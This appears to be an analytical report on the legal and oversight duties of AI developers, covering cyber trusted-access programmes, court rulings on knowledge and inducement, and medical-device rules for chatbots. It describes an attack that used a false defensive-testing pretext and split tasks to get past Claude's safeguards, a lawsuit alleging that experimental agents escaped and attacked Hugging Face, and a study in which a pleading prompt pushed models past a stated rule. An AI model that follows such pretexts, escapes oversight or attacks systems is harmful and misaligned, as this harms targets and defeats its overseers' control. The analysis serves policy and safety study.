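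Under OpenAI's Daybreak programme, models similarly refuse fewer requests from approved defenders. Daybreak Blue covers work such as analysing malware and checking repairs, while Daybreak Red covers advanced authorised testing and is open only to organisations. The company's newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards for Blue users and relax them only under Red. OpenAI leaves the reduced refusals off by default, so an approved customer must turn them on for a request. This setting could help an auditor by separating the work that somebody treated as security testing from the account's other activity.

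In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan to verify many defenders with Anthropic's decision to give only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview. By December, Anthropic was also accepting applications from individuals, though only for its lowest tier.

### What the companies check before they approve someone

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes their security work. Organisations attest that they have certain protections, which for the upper two tiers include background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

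For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for proof that the applicant does this kind of work. A testing firm can show a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A company's own testing team provides evidence of the company's security programme, along with certifications, published research or a redacted test report. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier "in depth in collaboration with the US government".

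OpenAI considers the applicant's identity and intended use, the risks, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Paying for a contract does not guarantee approval. According to OpenAI, individuals must also sign in with a physical security key, which makes it harder for a thief to take over an approved account.

These checks mostly establish what kind of person or organisation is applying, and they do this much more reliably than a user's statement in a conversation. Suppose 950 defenders and 50 attackers apply, and the reviewers admit 90% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers. The programme then has 855 defenders and 5 attackers, which reduces the attackers' share from 5% to about 0.6%. But if 1% of the admitted defenders later misuse their access, that adds eight or nine misusers, more than the five attackers who were admitted. A stricter identity check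 would not exclude these defenders, because they told the truth about themselves when they applied.

### The same user with a different target

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how approving a user changes a model's answers. In one example, a user asks for working code that demonstrates a published software flaw. The default model refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool for checking which versions are affected. The same model writes the code for a verified defender, who could use it to confirm that a repair has worked.

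The second request is to run the attack on a live server. This time the model also refuses the verified defender, and offers to help check systems that the defender owns. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, carries out the request. The example prompt names a server but gives no information about who owns it or whether the owner has agreed.

A bank's security engineer might use such a model to attack the bank's server, as her job requires, and later to attack a former employer's server. The first attack is lawful because the bank approved it, but the second may be a crime. Her identity, qualifications and account are the same both times, and the two requests might differ only in the server's address.

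OpenAI acknowledges this gap, saying that expanding access responsibly requires more confidence about the user's identity, the systems under attack and whether anyone has authorised the work. The application mainly addresses identity. The choice of target is part of how the model is used, and software can often observe it because an agent has to connect to a system to attack it. Authorisation depends on an agreement between the user and the system's owner, which does not appear in the user's passport or the agent's network traffic.

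Cybersecurity is still easier to police than many other fields, because whether the work is allowed depends largely on the system owner's permission. OpenAI's policy forbids dual-use security work done "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Someone has to judge the user's purpose to apply the first ground, but can check the other two against a document that says which systems the user may test and what the user may do to them.

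Other fields often have no owner whose permission would settle the matter. A virologist who asks how a mutation affects transmission may have a laboratory, a grant and an ethics committee, but no one can give permission for everyone a dangerous virus might infect. The call centre owns its recordings and has approved its own appraisals, but the appraisals are still unlawful.

Developers can also train a model to respect limits that the user states. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a restricted model, released in November 2026, that OpenAI trained to stay within the scope researchers set. This training should help when an honest tester lists three servers and the agent finds a route to a fourth, but it offers no protection if the tester lists a server that belongs to somebody else.

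### What attestation and audit add

An attestation is a formal statement that the person making it can be held accountable for. The engineer's employer might attest that she tests only systems whose owners have agreed. This doesn't stop her from testing other systems in the evening, but she can't later claim to have misunderstood the rule, and her employer has a reason to supervise her because it could lose its own access.

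Anthropic has extra requirements for security firms that want to use the model on behalf of clients. The firm must apply separately for each service and name a company officer who signs off. In the simplest arrangement, the firm's own staff run the model and give the client only finished work that they have reviewed. The client never prompts the model, so the firm controls what it is used for. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose users could prompt the model themselves, because people it had never checked would then choose the targets.

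An attestation made at the time of application has to be general, because most of the tests it covers haven't happened yet. The experience with fentanyl suggests that much can go wrong when a general promise is applied to individual cases. An auditor can reduce this risk by comparing a sample of logged sessions with the owners' written permissions.

If a share q of an organisation's sessions break the rules and the auditor picks m sessions at random, the chance of picking at least one bad session is about

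1 − (1 − q)^m.

If 2% of sessions are in breach, an auditor who recognises every breach on sight has a 64% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 50 sessions, and a 95% chance in a sample of 150. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the chance with 150 sessions falls to 78%. An auditor who has only the log would recognise few breaches, because an authorised attack and an unauthorised one can look the same. The permission letters therefore matter as much as the sample size.

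Both companies limit what approved users can do and continue to check them. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data, and by default a person may review what its automated monitoring flags. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. What a developer learns from these checks can also have legal consequences. Neither company's programme terms require customers to submit the owner's permission for each test. Unless an investigation begins, the customer is therefore left to compare the test with the permission, which is the check that would reveal most about authorisation.

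### Privacy

Closer checks require a developer to collect more information about its customers. Approved users may have to hand over identity documents, and their prompts can describe unrepaired flaws in their own systems. Anyone who stole these records would know where to attack. Customers may also worry about who else can read the records. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* says that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" have become "adjacent concepts".

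By default, Anthropic keeps all Fable users' data for 30 days, so ordinary customers are affected too. It plans to let eligible organisations store the data on infrastructure they control, where automated monitoring would still run. That would reduce the risk of one large theft. But the customer being inspected would then hold the logs, so an auditor would need some assurance that the customer had not altered them. Until the system is available, organisations that are already exempt from data retention can join the security programme without Anthropic keeping their data, so any later audit of them would depend mostly on their own records.

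### Exclusion

Formal checks favour people who already have credentials. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without an accreditation or a recent public credit must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work. Individuals can't get it, although independent researchers find many serious flaws. A capable researcher without the right documents is therefore refused, and the systems she would have repaired remain open to attack.

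In October 2026 Anthropic listed reasons why it might turn an organisation down, and some have nothing to do with competence, such as the legal environment in which the organisation operates and the risk that someone could compel it to share access. Anthropic also takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or use them for something else. Judging an organisation's purpose by its customers is a reasonable guess about risk, but it also affects a firm that only defends a police force's payroll system. Because the US government takes part in reviewing the top tier, a power company in another country may need US approval to test its own grid with the best tools.

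Anthropic reduces these drawbacks by letting rejected applicants reapply after seven days and leaving everyday tasks, such as reviewing code, open to everyone. How serious the remaining drawbacks are depends on how much better the restricted model is than the public one at the blocked work.

### Substitutes that anyone can download

An attacker whom both companies reject can still download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights, and run it without an identity check. The formula for OxyContin applies here too, but an open-weight model is usually less capable than the restricted one, whereas heroin was more dangerous than the pill it replaced. If 80% of rejected attackers switch to a model with which they do 60% as much harm, the check still prevents 52% of the harm they would have done. If open models improve until attackers can do as much harm with them, the same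 check prevents only 20%.

The benefit of restricting a capability may therefore shrink as open models improve, while the restriction continues to hinder defenders. Developers thus have reason to review their restrictions, as the FDA did with clozapine, and to relax those that no longer make a capability hard to get. They also have reason to give defenders early access, so that defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

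Switching to a downloaded model also leaves the developer with no record of the use, whether the user is an attacker or an honest researcher who switched because her application was rejected. An attacker who uses the developer's own service leaves logs, and the developer can close the account.

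## When knowing about a use creates a duty

A developer can learn a lot from its logs about how customers use its model. Whether it must then act depends on how much it knows and which area of law applies. In 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled twice for suppliers who knew customers were breaking the law, because neither supplier had encouraged it. Other rules require a supplier to report what it learns or stop a suspicious delivery, without treating it as having intended the misuse.

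### A ladder from ignorance to encouragement

Suppose a US statute copied the EU ban on reading employees' emotions, and a call centre broke it by using stress scores from a developer's model. The developer's position would depend on which of five steps it had reached.

| Step | In the stress example | Usual consequence in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Could have known | A careful developer would have realised that some call centres would use the scores in appraisals | Duties of reasonable design and warning, mainly against physical harm |
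| Knows that some users misuse the product | Its statistics show appraisals, but not whose | The same duties, and the developer can no longer say the misuse was unforeseeable |
| Knows of a particular misuse | One customer's log mentions appraisals | In some fields, a duty to report the misuse or stop supplying |
| Deliberately avoids knowing | It suspects that customer and stops keeping its log so as not to find out | Courts treat the developer as if it knew |
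| Encourages the misuse | Its sales team demonstrates an appraisal dashboard | Inducement, which can make the developer liable for the customer's violation |

A supplier can have duties about a use it never intended. In 1968 a federal appeals court rejected General Motors' argument that it had no duty to design cars for collisions because collisions are not a car's intended use. The court reasoned that collisions are foreseeable and that a safer design can reduce the injuries.

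Knowing about a particular person can add to those duties. Someone who lends a car to a driver he knows is drunk may be liable for the crash, under a rule called negligent entrustment. Like much of negligence law, the rule mainly protects people from physical injury. A call-centre agent who received an unfair appraisal would probably have to rely on a statute and show that it applied to the developer as well as the employer.

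### A heart drug with one use left off the label

The Supreme Court decided *Hikma v. Amarin* on 4 June 2026. Amarin sells the drug icosapent ethyl as Vascepa. The FDA approved it in 2012 for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a fat in the blood, and in 2019 for a more common use, reducing cardiovascular risk in certain patients who already take statins. Hikma wanted to sell a generic version. It had gotten Amarin's patents on the first use invalidated, but Amarin held two patents on the second.

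US law lets a generic manufacturer seek approval for only the unpatented uses of a drug and omit the patented ones from its label, which is then called a "skinny label". The FDA approved Hikma's skinny label in May 2020, and Amarin sued that November, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Hikma Pharmaceuticals USA Inc. v. Amarin* (2026). Amarin alleged that Hikma was inducing doctors to prescribe the generic for the patented use.

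The Supreme Court lists three elements of inducement in patent law:

- another person directly infringes the patent;
- the defendant takes active steps to encourage the infringement;
- the defendant knows that the acts it encourages infringe the patent.

Hikma could easily foresee the infringement because every state allows or requires pharmacies to replace a brand-name drug with its cheaper generic, whatever the doctor prescribed it for. The law firm Mintz (2026) reports that the Court accepted that generic manufacturers "surely know (and perhaps even expect)" that people will use their products in infringing ways. But that knowledge did not make them liable, because liability depended on whether they took active steps to encourage infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Patent Infringement Liability for "Skinny Label" Generic Drugs* (2026) explains why Amarin's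 allegations fell short.

| What Amarin relied on | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Hikma's label still described a study of patients taking statins | By law, the label had to match Amarin's except for the omitted use |
| Press releases called the drug the "generic equivalent" of Vascepa | This was true, and standard practice in the industry |
| Press releases gave Vascepa's total sales, for both uses | Too vague to count as encouragement |
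| Hikma did not tell doctors to avoid the patented use | An omission is not an active step |

The lower court had let the case proceed because a doctor could read these statements together as an instruction to prescribe the drug for the patented use. The justices unanimously rejected that test. According to the Fed Circuit Blog (2026), Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson said that statements count only if they are "designed to stimulate" infringement, not if they merely could stimulate it.

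A manufacturer can still induce infringement by hinting. Baker Donelson's *Key takeaways on induced patent infringement after Supreme Court decision* notes that the Court refused Hikma's request to require express encouragement. Implied encouragement is enough if it is affirmative and its audience would clearly understand it. Acclarent's sales staff prompted surgeons to bring up steroids and let them practise with coffee creamer, which would probably have counted as encouragement under that test.

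By the same reasoning, a developer that truthfully advertised its model as "as accurate as the leading speech model" would not be encouraging its use for staff appraisals, even if it knew that customers used the leading model for them. Offering a template called "quarterly agent scorecard", with a column for stress, would be much closer to encouragement.

### Internet pirates and terrorist propaganda

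Hikma knew of infringement in general, but Cox Communications, an internet provider, had reports about particular customers. Music companies had sent it more than 163,000 infringement notices from a monitoring firm, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). The companies said Cox kept repeat offenders online for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who didn't pay, and a jury awarded them $1 billion.

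On 25 March 2026 all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that Cox was not liable for its subscribers' copyright infringement. Lower courts had long held that a company could be liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion for seven of the justices leaves only two routes to this kind of liability, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains. The company must have induced the infringement, or its service must be "tailored to" infringement, meaning it has no substantial lawful use. Neither was true of Cox, so continuing to serve a subscriber it knew was infringing did not make it liable.

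Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Jackson, agreed with the result but thought the opinion needlessly closed off other theories, such as aiding and abetting.

The Court had considered aiding and abetting three years earlier in *Twitter v. Taamneh*. A gunman from the Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on 1 January 2017. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that covers anyone who "knowingly" gives "substantial assistance" to an act of international terrorism. The companies knew that the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and the relatives said they had done too little to remove it.

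The justices unanimously dismissed the claim in May 2023. The platforms had treated the group like any other user, their recommendation software worked the same way for all content, and nobody alleged that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack. The Court held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and saw no general duty for a company to cut off customers it discovers are using its service illegally. In *Hikma*, the Court relied on *Taamneh* to say that "mere omissions, inactions, or nonfeasance" are not inducement, according to Nixon Peabody's *Supreme Court tightens active steps requirement for skinny label inducement claims* (2026).

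These rulings help AI developers, whose general-purpose models have many lawful uses. But a model may write the ransom note or draw the infringing picture itself, while an internet provider only carries files that others made. A court could treat that as participation, or even as the developer's own infringement, which *Cox* does not cover. The developer would reply that its model, like the platforms' software, treats every user alike. *Taamneh* also left open the possibility of liability when the goods are unusually dangerous. It cited a 1943 decision against a drug company that had sold a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month and offered discounts for large orders. An ordinary practice needed a few hundred weaker tablets a year.

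### Choosing not to find out

A supplier can't escape the knowledge requirement by deliberately avoiding the facts. *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) concerned a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. SEB, a French company, held the US patent. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patent, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's. He found no infringement, and Pentalpha sold the fryers to American retailers.

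The Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that Pentalpha could be treated as having known of the infringement because it was wilfully blind. A defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A reckless person, who only disregards a serious risk, doesn't meet this test, and neither does a negligent one, who should have known of the risk but didn't.

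A zero-retention contract, under which a developer agrees not to store a customer's prompts, therefore isn't wilful blindness in itself. A hospital has good reasons to want one, and the developer may not suspect the hospital of anything. It would be different if a call centre emailed the developer about its appraisal plans and the sales team responded by moving the account to zero retention so that nobody could confirm what the scores were for.

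Even then, the developer would only be in the position of a supplier who knows about the use. Since *Hikma* and *Cox*, such knowledge has not been enough for inducement, which also requires active encouragement. Wilful blindness matters more under laws where knowledge itself creates a duty.

### Reporting without taking the blame

Medical device manufacturers have such a duty. When a manufacturer becomes aware of information reasonably suggesting that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, it must report the event to the FDA, normally within 30 days. It must also report some malfunctions, even if nobody was hurt. The duty covers harm from user error and applies whether or not the use was on the label. Under the regulations, a report is not an admission that the device caused the harm.

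A report does not commit the manufacturer to anything about intent, so the FDA can ask for one on much weaker evidence than a prosecutor would need. If a steroid put in a balloon designed for saline seriously injured someone, the balloon's manufacturer would have to report the injury, but the report would not make it a seller of steroid devices. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, so the manufacturer hears about some events from people who were present.

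A US regulation from 1971 requires distributors of opioids and other controlled drugs to "design and operate a system" to detect suspicious orders, and to report those orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit upheld the DEA's decision to revoke one distributor's registration. The court confirmed that, after reporting a suspicious order, a distributor must either refuse to ship it or investigate until the suspicion is gone.

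The distributor can do this without working out why any patient wants a pill, because its own records show order sizes. A congressional investigation found that distributors had shipped 20.8 million opioid pills over about a decade to two pharmacies in Williamson, West Virginia, a town of about 2,900 people. That is roughly 7,000 pills per resident. Some customers came from elsewhere, but the volume alone was reason enough for distributors to ask questions.

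Thousands of state and local governments sued. In 2022 the three largest distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, finalised a settlement of up to $21 billion over 18 years, without admitting wrongdoing. They also agreed to set up an independent clearinghouse that combines their data. Until then, a pharmacy could split a suspicious order among the three distributors, and each would see only a third of it. A customer can split a forbidden project among three AI developers in the same way.

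US law requires an online provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to a national clearing centre, but does not require it to search for such material. OpenAI searches anyway, and made about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025. A similar duty to report unlawful appraisals would be harder to meet, because someone would first have to establish what the scores were for.

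### What developers can observe

An AI developer's knowledge depends heavily on how it supplies the model.

| Form of supply | What reaches the developer | Who holds the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access with logs | Every request and answer, stored for a time, and the account behind them | The customer, for whatever happens outside the service |
| Hosted access with zero retention | Every request while the model processes it; afterwards, at most a classifier's result | The customer |
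| Resale through a cloud company | Depends on the contract; often only totals | The cloud company and the customer |
| A system that the customer runs | Whatever the customer chooses to share | The customer |
| Open weights | Download counts, published projects and news reports | Each user |

A developer can know of a particular misuse from ordinary logs, but if it releases a model's weights, it will rarely know more than that some users misuse the model. It can know just as little about what a customer it knows by name does with a model on classified systems, such as those that run Claude Gov.

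A host knows much more about each use than a drug manufacturer does. Hikma can find out how many capsules it sold and may buy statistics on prescriptions, but it doesn't observe doctors prescribing the drug or patients taking it. Every use of a hosted model passes through the developer's computers, often with the user's explanation. However, the host usually doesn't learn what happens afterwards. A drug manufacturer may receive an adverse-event report about a patient's heart attack, but the developer receives no report when a call-centre agent loses her bonus over a score of 71.

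A developer can also handle a request without knowing what it contains. No staff could read millions of conversations a day, so developers rely on software to summarise them, such as Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024. Clio uses a model to extract features such as the topic from each conversation, then groups similar conversations. The model describes each group without private details and arranges the groups into a hierarchy. Clio drops groups with too few users. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts generating spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

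OpenAI and outside economists published a similar analysis in September 2025. They used software to sort a sample of more than a million ChatGPT conversations by type of use, without any researcher reading them, and found that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work.

By design, this kind of analysis mostly shows a developer that some users do something, without identifying them. A summary might show that 3% of stress-score requests mention appraisals. To find a particular misuse, the developer would have to trace that group of requests back to the accounts that made them, which Anthropic allows for safety investigations.

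Published misuse reports show that developers learn about particular cases. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. The attackers told the model they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests, and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless separately. The false purpose deceived the model for a while, but Anthropic's investigators recognised the pattern of activity, banned the accounts and warned the targets. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on accounts it has closed for fraud, hacking and covert propaganda. These reports cover only what the companies found, so they are poor evidence of how much misuse there is.

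People may expect a company to do more than close an account. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia whose chats had described gun violence. It considered telling the police, but decided that the chats did not show credible or imminent planning. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI has since said that under its revised rules it would have told the police. With a lower threshold for reporting, companies would also report many people who were writing fiction or venting.

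### What the states allege against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in eight state courts. Florida had sued in June, and Texas sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in October (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). No court has yet decided whether the eight states' allegations are true.

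The states' main allegation is that OpenAI deceptively presented ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they also include help with planning mass shootings.

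The allegations involve several degrees of knowledge. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states say that the harms were foreseeable, meaning that OpenAI could have known about them. They also say that whistleblowers' warnings should have made OpenAI aware of the dangers. And they accuse it of collecting children's data without taking proper steps to find out which users are children, which comes close to accusing it of not wanting to know. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) goes further, alleging that OpenAI and Altman acted "despite knowing the danger" and that the company has access to whatever people tell ChatGPT, however sensitive.

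Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa's attorney general quoted Altman as saying the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". If she uses the remark in court, it will help show that OpenAI expected some harm, but not that it wanted any. The makers of cars and medicines could say much the same.

OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. In August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards. According to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), a researcher at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, questions whether OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers.

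Consumer protection law gives the states a way around *Cox* and *Hikma*. To win on deception, they need to show only that OpenAI misled the public about its own product, not that it encouraged a user's crime or shared anyone's purpose. Much of the alleged harm comes from what ChatGPT told the user, so the user's purpose matters less than it does for a stress score. The suits may therefore establish what a developer can claim about safety without settling what duty it has when a customer uses a harmless-looking output for a forbidden purpose.

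### Whether such duties reward not looking

If a company has duties only about what it knows, it can avoid them by not finding out. For example, in 1991 a US federal judge ruled that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it carried, because it had not reviewed the contents. In 1995 a New York judge held that its rival Prodigy could be liable for an anonymous post accusing a brokerage of fraud, largely because Prodigy screened what its users wrote.

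The US children's privacy law has a similar weakness. It covers a general-audience service only if the service has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting data from a child under 13, so a service that asks users their age can take on duties it would have avoided by not asking.

The incentive can be written down. Suppose a developer would act on whatever it found. Looking is then worth its while if

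g + F + B > m + k · a,

where m is the cost of looking, k is the number of misuses it would find, and a is the cost of acting on each. On the other side, g is what the developer gains from looking for its own reasons, F is the penalty it should expect for not looking, and B is the liability from which looking would protect it. A rule that depends only on knowledge sets F and B to zero.

Suppose looking for misuse costs a developer $2 million and turns up 500 cases that cost it another $4,000 each, for a total of $4 million. If looking also brings $1 million in better security and product research, the net cost is $3 million, and the developer won't look. But if a duty to monitor means that not looking carries a 20% chance of a $20 million fine, the expected fine, F, is $4 million, so the developer will look.

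The suspicious-order rule is a duty of this kind, and it has the same problems as any detector that raises false alarms. After the opioid settlement, distributors tightened their limits, and by 2023 pharmacists were complaining that they could not get enough of some medicines to fill valid prescriptions. Banks, which must report suspicious transactions, sent the US government about 4.6 million reports in 2023, far more than investigators can follow up. A developer with a similar duty would also have to read more of what its lawful customers write.

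Lawmakers can instead protect companies that monitor how people use their services. Congress reversed the Prodigy ruling in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which lets online services screen their users' posts without becoming liable as publishers. Section 230 may not cover text that a model writes, however. A 1998 copyright statute protects internet providers from liability for users' infringement if, among other conditions, they have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat offenders.

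Such a safe harbour is only as valuable as the liability it removes. If a provider expects $5 million in damages without it, B is $5 million and the developer in the example would look. If a court then decides that suppliers aren't liable anyway, B falls to zero and the developer stops looking. Sotomayor made this objection in *Cox*, arguing that internet providers no longer face any realistic risk of liability for their users' infringement and so have little reason to meet the statute's conditions. Thomas answered that the safe harbour is a defence and creates no duties of its own. That is a sound reading of the statute, but it doesn't answer her point about incentives.

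The doctrine of wilful blindness only partly corrects the incentive. It covers a developer that turns off one customer's log because it suspects that customer, but not one that never builds a monitoring system, because the *Global-Tech* test requires a belief about a particular customer and that developer has none.

Deception law applies to some of those developers, because a company that advertises its monitoring has to carry it out. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that its experimental agents carried out in July on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of constant oversight, but "ignored or missed signs" that the agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If California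 proves this, it will be a poor defence for OpenAI to say that it missed the signs. Deception law would be harder to apply to a developer that had made no promises about monitoring.

Hosts have their own reasons to look for misuse, so g is not zero. Attackers use up computing capacity and damage a company's reputation, and OpenAI reports far more abuse material than it would if it did only what the statute requires. Those reasons are weakest when the misuse is profitable and attracts little attention. For example, a developer has no commercial reason to investigate a call centre that pays its bills and uses stress scores to appraise its staff.

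For that kind of misuse, a duty to monitor would have to specify patterns that a host can detect without guessing at motives, as the opioid rule does. One such pattern would be a customer requesting stress scores by employee number every quarter. The developer could then ask the customer to state its purpose in writing, which a lawful customer could easily do. The duty would also have to fall on whoever holds the records, which for a resold model is often the cloud company.

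## General chatbots used as medical devices

In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a section of its chatbot where people can connect their medical records and fitness apps and ask questions about the data. OpenAI says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That statement matters legally because US law treats a product as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A user can still upload a blood test and ask what is wrong, and the model may well answer.

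### Software that advises doctors

In December 2016 Congress excluded some software from the legal definition of a device, including some that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies this exclusion. Decision-support software falls outside the definition only if it meets four conditions:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from a system that measures the body for a medical purpose.
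2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support a health care professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, and so not rely primarily on the software.

A program that scores depression from patients' voices would probably fail the first condition. A chatbot that reads a doctor's typed notes and lists possible diagnoses, with the guideline behind each, might meet all four. The same chatbot fails if it is meant to give that list to patients, because the third and fourth conditions mention only professionals. The FDA says that software making recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Congress relaxed the rules only where the advice reaches the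 patient through a trained person, as prescription drugs do.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued new guidance on decision support software on 6 January and replaced it with another version on 29 January. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options was a device. Such software still fails the third condition for not counting as a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the new position "a bit confusing". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes it as a softer stance within the same overall approach.

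For example, the FDA would tolerate software that recommends one particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It would also tolerate software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but not the risk in the next 24 hours. The FDA considers software for urgent decisions to fail the fourth condition, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning in an emergency.

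The maker of a single-task program can work out in advance when only one option is appropriate, but the maker of a general chatbot would have to do this for every illness a doctor might ask about.

The FDA also revised its policy on wellness products in January. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, low-risk software is not a device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection to disease. The FDA does not enforce the device rules for low-risk software that relates healthy habits to a lower risk of a chronic disease. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) adds that the agency does not plan to focus on wellness products that measure things such as blood glucose.

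A single conversation can cross all of these lines in a minute. Someone might ask a chatbot how to sleep better, then whether better sleep would lower his risk of diabetes, and then whether his latest test results mean he has it. A company can market its chatbot for the first two kinds of question, but some users will still ask the third.

### Telling a model where the line is

A company could try to stay outside device law by instructing its model not to act like a device. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested this on versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 from May and October 2024. They told each model that it was a decision-support tool in an outpatient doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it, and that it had to follow two rules to stay outside device law. It could only support a professional's decisions,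 and it could not replace or direct the professional's judgement. They also warned that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment directive would break the rules, especially in an urgent case.

Each model then received three requests. The first asked about preventive care for an invented patient. The second described the scenario's emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose). The third was a plea meant to overcome the model's resistance: "I am just an intern and I don't know what to do". Weissman and colleagues ran each of the five scenarios five times, which gave 25 answers per model to each request. They then repeated the experiment with longer instructions that included 48 examples of device and non-device software, copied from the FDA's 2022 guidance.

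| Request | GPT-4, short instructions | GPT-4, with 48 examples | Llama-3, short instructions | Llama-3, with 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| The intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The percentages are the share of final answers that gave device-like advice. Under the short instructions, Llama-3 at first gave such advice on preventive care too, in one of five family medicine runs and three of five psychiatry runs, but an apology then replaced the text on the screen. A separate filter seems to have corrected the model, which would make it a system-level safeguard.

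Each rate is based on only 25 answers, so Llama-3's true rate of giving device-like advice in emergencies could easily be 35% or 70%. GPT-4's result is clearer, since it gave such advice in all 25 emergencies under both sets of instructions. The plea was hardly needed, and GPT-4 gave device-like advice less often after it than before.

Crossing the legal boundary was often right for the patient. In the overdose scenario, GPT-4 advised calling the emergency services and giving naloxone, which a bystander can do. A model that followed its instructions would have withheld this potentially lifesaving advice. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but that is hard to reconcile with their table of examples, in which Llama-3 recommends aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, neither of which it treats. The crossing rate therefore measures how often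 the models ignored a legal boundary, and is a poor measure of how often their advice was dangerous.

Most of these answers would still fail at least one of the conditions after the FDA's 2026 changes. For example, naloxone may be the only appropriate option in an overdose, but software intended for such an urgent decision would still fail the fourth condition.

The percentages can't be applied to 2026 models, which generally follow long instructions better. The models in this test had all the information they needed to comply, including the rule, their role and the emergency. Better training could therefore correct the failure, but it wouldn't remove the conflict between the rule and the patient's interest. A model with better medical judgement might have more reason to break the rule. Tests of current models should therefore also count the times a model withholds help it should give.

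### "Not intended for diagnosis"

Weissman and colleagues say that the FDA does not regulate most language models because their makers disclaim medical use. But a disclaimer is only part of the evidence, because the FDA judges objective intent from a product's design and distribution as well as its maker's statements. Another article in the National Law Review advises makers of wellness products to review their marketing, in-app text, dashboards, notifications and support content "as one package", because any of these can contradict the stated purpose.

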